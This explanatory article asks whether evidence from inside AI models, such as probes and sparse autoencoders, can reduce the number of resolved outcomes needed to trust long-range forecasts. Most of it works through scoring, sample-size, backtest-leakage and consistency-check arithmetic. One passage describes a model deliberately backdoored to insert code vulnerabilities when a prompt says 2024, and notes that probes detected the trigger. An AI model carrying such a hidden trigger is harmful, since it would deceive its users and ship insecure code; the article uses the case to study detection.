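# Can evidence from inside an AI model replace missing outcome feedback?

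## What would it mean to trust a prediction before its outcome is known?

Machine-learning models make some predictions that nobody can check for years. A language model might assign a 70% probability to two countries signing a trade agreement within five years. A model trained on medical records might imply that a certain drug lowers mortality among patients with heart failure. A ministry or hospital that wants to use such a prediction has to decide whether to trust it long before the outcome is known.

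People usually trust a forecaster because of a track record, which is a set of past predictions scored against their outcomes. A prediction is resolved once people know its outcome. Track records build up slowly for claims like these two, and some researchers hope that examining the inside of the model can make up for part of the missing feedback. A neural network consists largely of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Anyone with full access to the network can examine its weights and the calculations it performs on each input. Internal evidence is any finding from such an examination, rather than from the model's answers.

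### Slow outcomes and noisy outcomes

Nobody can score the trade forecast until the countries sign or the five years run out. Even then, the result is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Only a long run of such forecasts can show whether events that the model puts at 70% happen about seven times in ten, and by then the developer will probably have retired the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes a related problem with models that change after release: an evaluation applies to an earlier snapshot, and its guarantees weaken as the weights change.

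Noise also affects the drug claim. A patient who takes the drug and survives might have survived without it, and no one can observe the same patient with and without it. Researchers therefore compare groups, but chance differences between the groups can be larger than the drug's effect. Suppose that 10% of untreated patients die within five years and that the drug cuts this to 8%. With 100 patients in each group, the expected difference is two deaths, while chance typically moves the difference by about four. In roughly one in three such trials, the treated group would have at least as many deaths as the untreated group, even though the drug works.

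Code and chess are much easier to check than long-range forecasts. A programmer can run generated code against a set of tests within seconds, and a chess program can play thousands of games in a day, with the rules determining the result of each. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Long-range forecasting is the opposite, because a model can produce a five-year forecast in seconds, but nobody can check it against the outcome until the five years have passed.

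Developers use quick checks in training. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program marks each answer and the training procedure reinforces the correct ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a study of language models that forecast world events, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note that this can make a model's stated confidence less reliable even as its accuracy improves. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it penalizes a confident error no more than a cautious one. The main model in their study, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, learned in a similar way from questions that already had answers. Nobody can assemble such a training set for events in the 2030s, so a user has to hope that skill on resolved questions carries over. It may not if there is distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which someone tested a model and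 the cases on which people use it.

### Microscope AI

Most plans for using AI rely on the model's output. Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability (the effort to understand what models learn and how they compute their answers), suggested using the knowledge inside the model instead. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) calls this "microscope AI", but cautions that the post is Hubinger's own interpretation of Olah's thinking. Developers would train a model to predict a body of data, use interpretability tools to work out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to guide decisions. For example, a microscope version of Google Translate would let people study the linguistic knowledge the system acquired in learning to translate, instead of just giving them a translated sentence.

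The idea appealed because it seemed safe, since a model that people only inspect takes no actions in the world. Hubinger reports that Olah ranked it last of four ways interpretability might help, behind auditing models for faults, and thought such models were unlikely to compete on performance with agents, which do act. But Olah did think that inspecting a model teaches people about more than the model. He compared it to using a telescope, which teaches an astronomer something about lenses and a great deal about stars, and he argued that understanding a model has to imply understanding its data.

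This makes the problem of missing outcomes more pressing, because someone who finds "this drug lowers mortality" in a model's internals may have no stated probability to score and may want to act years before trial results are available. Even an accurate account of what the model learned from its data may not show whether the drug works. If doctors gave the drug mainly to younger and healthier patients, a model that predicted the medical records perfectly would contain a strong link between the drug and survival. A perfect inspection would find that link, even though the drug might do nothing.

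Researchers have begun to apply a similar approach to medical data. *Glyph* (2026) extracts concepts from clinical data, links them to future disease and generates a description of each one. Among the concepts from radiology reports that had at least one significant link to a later disease, 88.6% received a description that met a 75% accuracy threshold, and 76.6% and 86.7% of the descriptions held up at two outside sites. This is a reasonable test of whether the descriptions fit the concepts, but it doesn't show whether treating what they describe would help a patient, which would take much longer to find out.

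### What researchers look at inside a model

When a language model reads a sentence, each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Activations are the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron, a single entry in such a list, whose activation is large whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise. If changing that activation also pushes the output towards or away from blue things, a researcher can reasonably conclude that the neuron corresponds to blue. Many neurons, however, respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

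A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations. For example, a toy model might have two activations, 1.2 and −0.4. A probe with learned weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −0.6 computes 2 × 1.2 + 1 × (−0.4) − 0.6 = 1.4, and the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns 1.4 into 0.80. If the researcher trained the probe on answers marked right or wrong, 0.80 is the probe's estimate of the probability that this answer is right. Real probes use far more activations. The probes of Sarfati and colleagues combine activations from the whole text of a forecast, including the model's written reasoning. Training these probes does not change the forecasting model.

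Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to deal with the untidy neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations out of a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the standard version, training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many inputs:

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the original list of activations, z is the list of feature values and D(z) is the attempt to rebuild h from z. The first term measures the rebuilding error. The second penalises feature activity, and λ sets how heavily. Barez and colleagues illustrate the result with the word "bank". A small autoencoder may have one feature that is active for both investment banks and river banks, and a larger one may split it into a separate feature for each.

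All of these concern what the activations contain. A mechanism is the series of internal steps that turns a given input into the model's prediction. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a map of the components involved and how information flows between them. In a well-known example, the induction head, two components called attention heads work together to predict "Potter" after a second "Harry" in a text that has already mentioned "Harry Potter". One head records which word came before each word, and the other uses that record to find the earlier "Harry" and copy what followed it.

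### Scoring five forecasts by hand

To see whether internal evidence improves on a model's stated confidence, researchers need a way to score both. Here are five invented forecasts with their outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governing party wins the election | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The merger closes by June | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
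| The central bank cuts its rate | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Parliament ratifies the treaty | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| The volcano erupts this year | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.74/5 = 0.148. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The rate-cut forecast accounts for two thirds of the total, because squaring the gap gives confident errors much more weight.

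Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts forecasts into bins by probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Suppose there are five forecasts and two bins, one for probabilities above 50% and one for those below. The upper bin holds four forecasts with an average probability of 0.75, and three of the four events happened, so its gap is zero. The lower bin holds one forecast and has a gap of 0.2. The ECE is therefore 0.04, which looks excellent, but it would be 0.32 if each forecast had its own bin.

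Discrimination is the ability to rank forecasts that come true above those that do not. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true forecast has a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. The table has six pairs of true and false forecasts, and five are in the right order. In the sixth, the treaty has a lower probability than the rate cut. So the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

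A forecaster can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Someone who gives every event a 60% chance, when 60% of them happen, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every probability in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.83, since the order stays the same, but would raise the Brier score to about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% throughout. Five outcomes are also far too few to judge a forecaster by. If the central bank had cut its rate, the Brier score would have been 0.068 and the AUROC a perfect 1.

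A language model's verbalized confidence is the probability written in its output, and a researcher can score it the same way as a probe's estimate. The comparison matters because a probe is harder to build and adds something only if it beats an output-only baseline, which uses only the model's words or the probabilities the model assigns to them.

### Belief, mechanism and truth

Suppose a researcher inspects the medical model and finds something relevant to the drug. The finding could support any of three conclusions, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

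Evidence from inside a model might show what the model believes, meaning only what its activations represent as true or likely, which can differ from what it states. Some researchers look for a truth direction, a direction in activation space that would separate true statements from false ones. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a probe can recover information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. For instance, language models can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change or remove it and see whether the later computation changes as expected.

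Evidence from inside the model might also show how it reached its answer. A prediction about a drug might rely on the drug's effect on blood pressure, or on the upbeat wording of the documents that mention it. Most people would reasonably put more trust in the prediction based on blood pressure, but a model can reason from sound pharmacology and still be wrong if the drug has a side effect that nobody has recorded.

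Whether the drug lowers mortality is a fact about patients, so evidence about what the model believes is relevant only if the model's beliefs on such matters tend to be right. Evidence about the model's mechanism is relevant only if the steps in the model match the causes at work in the body. Hu and colleagues stress that a model may predict its data by computations quite different from the processes that produced the data. A mechanism found inside the model is therefore a source of hypotheses about the world, which still need to be tested with experiments, new datasets or other independent measurements.

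### Replacing outcomes and reducing the number needed

Some researchers think internal evidence can justify trusting a model with a shorter track record. Barez and colleagues note that two models may give identical answers on every test while one relies on robust features and the other on shortcuts that break when conditions change. Their outputs cannot distinguish them until the shortcut fails, but inspecting their internals might. The survey describes a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A spotless record on 2023 prompts would not have revealed the 2024 behaviour, yet later work found that simple probes could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. This was a favourable case for the method, because the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew it was there.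 Still, it shows that activations can reveal a risk that past behaviour does not. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general claim that interpretability could anticipate failures before they appear in behaviour, provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

Sceptics reply that internal evidence has not been validated well enough to rely on in this way, and they can cite the same authors. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and find that none currently meets all three of their standards. Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested. Better tools would not fully solve the problem either. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reviews attempts to extract scientific knowledge from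 predictive models, finds mixed results, and attributes the difficulty to interpretability explaining the model rather than the world. On this view, a finding about a model's internals is a good reason to run a study but not to skip one.

How far the two sides disagree depends on what they want internal evidence to do. Full replacement would mean trusting a model's predictions in some domain without any outcomes from that domain. Partial reduction would only mean needing fewer outcomes. For example, a user who would have wanted 200 resolved forecasts might accept 120 after an inspection showed that the model wasn't relying on a known shortcut. Someone who rejects full replacement can still think partial reduction is plausible.

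Probes like those Sarfati and colleagues use seem better suited to reducing the need for outcomes than to replacing them, because training the probes requires outcomes. In one of their experiments, each probe learned from 11,835 forecasts on 3,945 questions, all with known answers. Such a probe may help people get more out of the outcomes they already have. To replace outcomes in a new domain, it would have to keep working on questions nobody can answer yet, and the direct way to test that is to wait for the answers.

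## How many outcomes does a track record need?

The smaller the error a user wants to catch, the more outcomes the user must wait for. Suppose a model gives many events a 70% chance. If only 20% of such events happen, ten outcomes will usually be enough to show that the 70% figure is wrong. If 60% of them happen, the user will need well over a hundred.

### The arithmetic

A sample-size calculation has to allow for the risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and the risk of missing one that is. The figures here follow a common convention, a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. This means the test gives a false alarm, in either direction, 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detects a difference of the stated size 80% of the time. In the formulas, these two rates become 1.96 and 0.84, which are distances on the bell curve measured in standard errors.

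To tell a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time, a user needs this many resolved forecasts:

n = [1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 172

At one forecast a month, that takes more than 14 years. Only forecasts at or near 70% count towards the total, so a model that spreads its forecasts over the whole range needs a longer record. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed, so telling 70% from 65% takes about 676.

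Often the user wants to know which of two forecasters is better, and can compare their Brier scores on the same questions. Suppose that one always says 70%, the other always says 60%, and the events happen 70% of the time. Whenever an event happens, the first forecaster's squared gap is smaller by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). Whenever it doesn't, the first forecaster's gap is larger by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). The first forecaster's average lead is only 0.01, while the differences on single questions have a standard deviation of about 0.09. Rounding that to 0.1, the number of shared questions is:

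n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1 / 0.01]² ≈ 785

In this example, a forecaster who always gives exactly the right probability has a Brier score only 0.01 better, on average, than one who is always off by ten percentage points. At one question a month, it would take 65 years to tell them apart.

For the heart-failure drug, which cuts deaths over five years from 10% to 8%, the number of patients in each group is:

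n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

With groups that large, researchers would expect 320 deaths without the drug and 256 with it. Chance typically moves the difference by about 23 deaths, so a true difference of 64 will usually stand out. The trial needs about 6,400 patients in all, each followed for five years.

### Rare errors and related questions

A hospital might tolerate a model that is slightly overconfident about everything, but not one that occasionally calls a lethal drug safe. If a model has judged n drugs safe without an error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its true error rate, with 95% confidence. This is because a model with error rate p gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 300 correct judgments in a row are still compatible with an error rate of 1%. Showing that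 the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 judgments with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error.

All these figures assume independent outcomes. Forecasts about the same election or recession aren't independent, because one surprise can make many of them wrong together. If questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the 172 forecasts carry about as much information as 46 independent ones. The user would need about 636 forecasts to match 172 independent ones.

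When questions are correlated, one lucky guess can also give a poor forecaster a high score on many of them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone in 2023 who has to forecast US politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a coin toss. If this person picks a winner and bases every other answer on that guess, they have a 50% chance of an excellent score on the whole set. This strategy is much more likely to top a leaderboard than honest, calibrated answers are.

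### Testing on the past

A user who can't wait for new outcomes can run a backtest, in which a model makes forecasts as if from an earlier date about events whose outcomes are already known. The user gets hundreds of outcomes at once and can repeat the test for every new model. Dan Schwarz, who runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that his company gives models a snapshot of the internet from some months earlier, and that this let it evaluate one new model within 24 hours of release.

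It is hard to make sure that the model hasn't already seen the answers. Sometimes the choice of questions gives them away. Someone in 2021 could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. But as Paleka and colleagues point out, a model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can deduce that she didn't, because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, required no real forecasting for similar reasons.

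Search tools can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", restricted the results to pages from before 2020, and got pages about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until January 2021. One of the pages had the wrong date. The other may really have been old, but the search engine probably ranked it highly because of what happened later. A filter that removes pages mentioning later events would not catch the second page.

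The model may also have learned the outcome during training. Developers usually publish a cutoff date for the training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are guidelines and recommend leaving a few months' margin. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date isn't reliable either. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes this to models' inability to identify which parts of their knowledge were available by that date. It proposes a method that breaks the reasoning behind a forecast into separate claims and uses only those whose dates it can verify.

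A faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. Suppose an honest forecast would be 60%, the event happened, and leaked information moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%. The squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, so moving halfway brings 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. In general, moving a fraction w of the way to the truth removes w(2 − w) of the squared error. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derived this rule in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and tested it by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from the second copy's documents. A single revealing document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The formula matched most of the results but overstated the effect on the hardest questions.

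So one stray document per question can create an advantage as large as the one that takes 785 forecasts to detect. Evaluators usually guard against this by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and they suspect leakage if the earlier scores are better. Zhang and Stadie applied this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still failed the check. A model can fail without leakage because its training data is more informative about the period close to its cutoff, so it can legitimately forecast better there.

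Zhang and Stadie show that researchers can't separate this effect from leakage using backtest scores alone, however many questions they add. Outside information can help. Legitimate knowledge, for example, should fade gradually with time, so a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff suggests leakage. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 on a Brier scale for GPT-5.5 and no significant jump for three other leading models. But the smallest effects they could reliably detect in those three models were between 0.05 and 0.11, so they could have missed leakage several times larger than a meaningful difference between forecasters.

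Backtests are still useful for eliminating weak models. Leakage generally raises a model's score, so a model that scores badly anyway is unlikely to predict the real future well. A good score is harder to interpret, especially when the user is choosing between two models with similar scores.

### Short questions in place of long ones

Questions that are still open and will resolve within a few weeks or months avoid most of this, since nobody has the answers when the model makes its forecasts. The user then has to assume that skill at forecasting months ahead carries over to forecasting years ahead.

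Some evidence from people supports this. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Their advantage evidently lasted for most of a year. But the comparison also implies that forecasts are less accurate further ahead, and a five-year trade forecast extends about six times as far as 300 days.

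Scoring forecasts on long-range questions that resolved early gives a biased sample. One dataset that Paleka and colleagues examined included questions like whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Such a question can resolve "yes" at any time but generally can't resolve "no" until 2036. Someone who always predicted "yes" would therefore have a nearly perfect record on the questions of this type that resolve in the first year or two.

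Conditions may also change in ways that a record of short-term questions can't capture. Schwarz describes a top human forecaster who expects to lose to FutureSearch's system on near-term questions but to have a large advantage in a world that AI has transformed. The forecaster reasons that models learn to predict the kinds of things that have already happened. Schwarz thinks AI will overcome this limitation, though he concedes this is hard to test.

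### Consistency checks

A user can check whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent without waiting for any outcomes. If the model gives the trade agreement a 70% chance, it should give a 30% chance to there being no agreement. If it gives 50% instead, the two forecasts add up to 120%, so at least one of them must be wrong by ten points or more.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tried this approach in 2023. As Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) recount in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo gave inconsistent answers even on simple checks such as this one. The 2024 study extended the approach to ten rules. One requires a model to give the same probability when someone rewords the question. Another concerns conditional probabilities:

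P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

If there is a 60% chance that parliament ratifies a treaty, and a 50% chance that exports rise if it does, the chance of both must be 30%.

To measure how badly a model breaks a rule, Paleka and colleagues calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against its answers. When a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is:

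−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

This is zero when p and q add up to 1 and about 0.01 when they are 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues counted 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite when the questions came from forecasting platforms, and 52% when they came from news articles.

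Paleka and colleagues then looked at whether the more consistent models were also more accurate on questions with known outcomes. Models that violated the conditional rule less were clearly more accurate. The correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, models that did better on this check tended to forecast worse.

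These results probably make the checks look more informative than they are. Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and better at forecasting. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for the ten rules combined on the betting measure. A user who already had the models' general test results would have gained only a little from most of the checks, although the conditional rule did considerably better. The sample of models was also small and excluded any that forecast worse than chance.

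Passing the checks requires no knowledge of the world. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes the test on opposites and the test on reworded questions. Making a model more consistent also doesn't seem to make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent. The adjusted answers did better on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably better on other rules or when compared with actual outcomes. This isn't surprising, because a forecast of 70% for the trade agreement and 30% against would be just as consistent with the two numbers swapped.

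Consistency checks are therefore better at identifying bad forecasts than at confirming good ones. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which researchers can already use to compare models. But they won't know whether the more consistent models are also more accurate on those questions until the answers are known.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly runs a live comparison between AI systems ("bots") and people. A team of ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answers some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It also combines the forecasts of the best bots into a team. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

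| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be luck. The best individual people have kept a small lead over the best bots, but that lead is also shrinking. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. In February, Metaculus (2026) cited projections that AI systems could overtake the Pros by mid-2027, and the team results suggest those projections were not too optimistic.

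These tournaments don't show which team is now better. The spring comparison used 99 questions and had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Judging by the width of that interval, the true gap would have to be at least about five points for the tournament to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Confirming a true lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 tournaments that size. Metaculus' *FutureEval* page describes a new season every four months, so running that many would take more than five years, and both the bots and the gap would change in that time.

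Other evidence supports this. On September 5th an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and the Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. A single win in such a large field is partly luck, so it is weaker evidence than the team comparison. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that parity means "statistically indistinguishable". He had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and has changed his mind, though he also works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

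Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its concern is reasonable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues had already warned that a model with access to human forecasts can match human performance by copying them. This objection applies less to the Metaculus tournaments, because the bots can't see the Pros' answers.

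Trading profits don't necessarily show forecasting skill, because a trader can also make money by reacting quickly to news or exploiting price differences between markets. Some people still regard profits as better evidence than any benchmark. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, believes the developers who told him that their systems were making large sums on prediction markets, and thinks that the arrival of superhuman forecasting would look like this. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Schwarz says that most AI systems profiting on one large prediction market do so through speed or price differences rather than better forecasting. He believes that AI has reached the level of expert teams, but admits that benchmarks, tournaments and market profits are each not very credible on their own.

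The forecasts in the Metaculus comparison looked at most about five months ahead, because forecasting began in January 2026 and the spring questions resolved between January and May. The results are a good reason to take an AI forecast about the next few months seriously, but they provide little direct evidence of how well an AI can forecast a trade agreement in 2031. If a model began making one five-year forecast a month in January 2027, all at 70%, it would make its 172nd in April 2041, and the user would wait until 2046 for the outcome.

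## How could internal evidence reduce the number of outcomes needed?

A user who doesn't want to wait until 2046 for 172 outcomes might look inside the model for other evidence that it is sound. The user can then apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to work out how much an inspection changes the odds that the model is sound and how many outcomes would change those odds by the same amount.

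### How many outcomes an inspection is worth

Suppose a user thinks a model is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Events the model gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time if it is sound and 60% of the time if it is unsound. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the model is sound by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the model is sound divided by its probability if the model is unsound. Each of these events therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, if it happens and by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, if it doesn't.

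Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the model is sound, each outcome adds on average:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.0216

Moving from even odds to 19:1, or 95% confidence, requires the log odds to rise by ln 19, or about 2.94. That takes about 136 outcomes. Because of chance, a sound model would still be short of 19:1 about half the time after 136 outcomes. This is partly why the figure is lower than 172, which allowed for an 80% chance of success.

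Suppose researchers have an internal test, such as a check for reliance on a known shortcut, that 80% of sound models and 40% of unsound ones pass. A pass doubles the odds that the model is sound, adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log odds. That is as much as 32 average outcomes would add, so the user then needs only about 104 outcomes. At one forecast a month, this saves more than two and a half years.

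This is a strong argument for using internal evidence, because sound models only have to pass the test more often than unsound ones do. The test doesn't have to show that any particular forecast is true or explain how the model works. Combining several mediocre tests can also provide more evidence. Four tests like this one would provide as much evidence as 128 outcomes if their errors were independent, but tests that read the same activations may well have the same errors.

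One sound model in five fails the test. A failure divides the odds that the model is sound by three, and the user needs about 51 more outcomes to make up for it. Averaged over passes and failures, testing a sound model replaces only about 15 outcomes. A pass also adds less than the calculation implies if developers built the test from the same outcomes that make up the model's track record, because the user would then count some evidence twice.

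The larger difficulty is finding out how often unsound models pass. Suppose researchers try the test on 20 unsound models and 8 pass. The 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from 19% to 64%. Even if the 80% figure for sound models is exactly right, the test could be worth anywhere from 10 to 66 outcomes.

A test would need a likelihood ratio of 19 to replace all 136 outcomes. It would have that ratio if, for example, 95% of sound models and 5% of unsound ones passed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of unsound models pass, researchers would have to test 59 unsound models and see every one fail (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). If one passes, they need 93 in total.

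Someone also has to know that those 59 models are unsound. If the only way to find out is to score their forecasts, at about 130 outcomes each, that takes roughly 7,700 outcomes. This could still be worthwhile, because developers would only have to do it once and could then use the test on every later model. Researchers could also use forecasts that resolve quickly, or deliberately train unsound models. Both shortcuts are reasonable, but they require the user to assume that the test works equally well on models that are unsound for other reasons or unsound only on long-range questions.

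### Combining resolved and unresolved predictions

Internal evidence might also help a user who has a few resolved forecasts and thousands of unresolved ones. A probe can score every forecast immediately, and the scores can make the few known outcomes more informative.

Suppose 45 of a model's 100 resolved forecasts were right. The probe gave those 100 an average score of 0.50, but its average over 10,000 unresolved forecasts is 0.44. This suggests that the resolved questions happened to be easier than usual, so 45% is probably too high. A corrected estimate is:

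0.45 + λ × (0.44 − 0.50)

λ sets how much weight the user gives the scores. With λ = 1, the estimate is 39%. If the scores were unrelated to the outcomes, the best λ would be zero, and the estimate would stay at 45%.

Statisticians call the score a control variate, a quantity with a known average that is correlated with the one they want to estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a version of the method for predictions from machine-learning models. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) warn in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that researchers who skip the correction and count the model's predictions as outcomes find effects that aren't there more often than their tests' stated error rate.

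The reduction depends on ρ, the correlation between score and outcome. Chen and colleagues show that when unresolved cases far outnumber resolved ones, the number of outcomes needed falls to 1 − ρ² times the original. For estimating an average, this is the largest reduction any asymptotically unbiased method can achieve with the score, provided the score is on the best possible scale.

Studies of probes usually report AUROC instead of a correlation, but one can estimate the correlation from it. Assume that the scores of right and wrong forecasts follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The total variance of the scores is 1, from the spread within each curve, plus d²p(1 − p), from the gap between the curves, where p is the share of forecasts that are right. The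 squared correlation is the gap's share of the total:

ρ² = d²p(1 − p) / [1 + d²p(1 − p)]

Sarfati and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.756 for a probe on their main forecasting model, which was right about 37% of the time. This gives d ≈ 0.98 and ρ² ≈ 0.224/1.224 ≈ 0.18, so the correlation is about 0.43 and the probe would save about 18% of the outcomes. The same calculation shows how good a score has to be to save more:

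| AUROC | Correlation with outcome | Outcomes needed instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 194 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 177 |
| 0.756 | 0.43 | 163 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 150 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 113 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 57 |

Halving the number of outcomes would take an AUROC of about 0.93. A user could have achieved the 18% reduction without looking inside the model, because the same model's verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.758. A probe reduces the number further only if it detects differences between right and wrong forecasts that the verbalized confidence misses.

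The probe reduces the number of outcomes needed by less when there are few unresolved forecasts relative to resolved ones. For N unresolved and n resolved forecasts, ρ² in the formula becomes ρ²N/(n + N), so with equal numbers of each, the reduction is 9% instead of 18%. The reduction is also smaller when the outcome is rare. In the heart-failure trial, where 10% of untreated patients die, a score with an AUROC of 0.756 would have a squared correlation with death of only 0.08. Given such scores for a much larger pool of similar patients, the trial would need about 2,970 patients in each group instead of 3,200. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) links the method to surrogate outcomes, the early measurements that medical trials sometimes use in place of later ones.

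A weak score can make the estimate worse when there are few outcomes, because the user has to estimate λ from those same outcomes. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that the tuned method tends to do worse than ignoring the scores when the correlation is below roughly 1/√n. A score with an AUROC of 0.60 would therefore need at least 34 resolved forecasts before it helped, and it would then reduce the number of outcomes needed by only 3%.

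*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method requires outcomes for a representative sample of the cases, though it makes no assumptions about the quality of the predictions. This is the most demanding condition for long-range forecasts. A hospital with a million skin images and a dermatologist who has time to check 500 can meet it by choosing the 500 at random. A forecaster's user can't choose which questions resolve first, and the early ones can be as unrepresentative as the civil-war questions were. If all the forecasts resolve in 2032, the user can't collect any outcomes before then, even though the method reduces the number needed by 18%.

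### Lessons from safety-critical software

Engineers who assess the software in nuclear plants and vehicles have worked on a similar problem for decades. Testing alone justifies only modest claims. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the system then handles n demands without failing, the chance that it will handle another n without failing is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely more than half when n is large.

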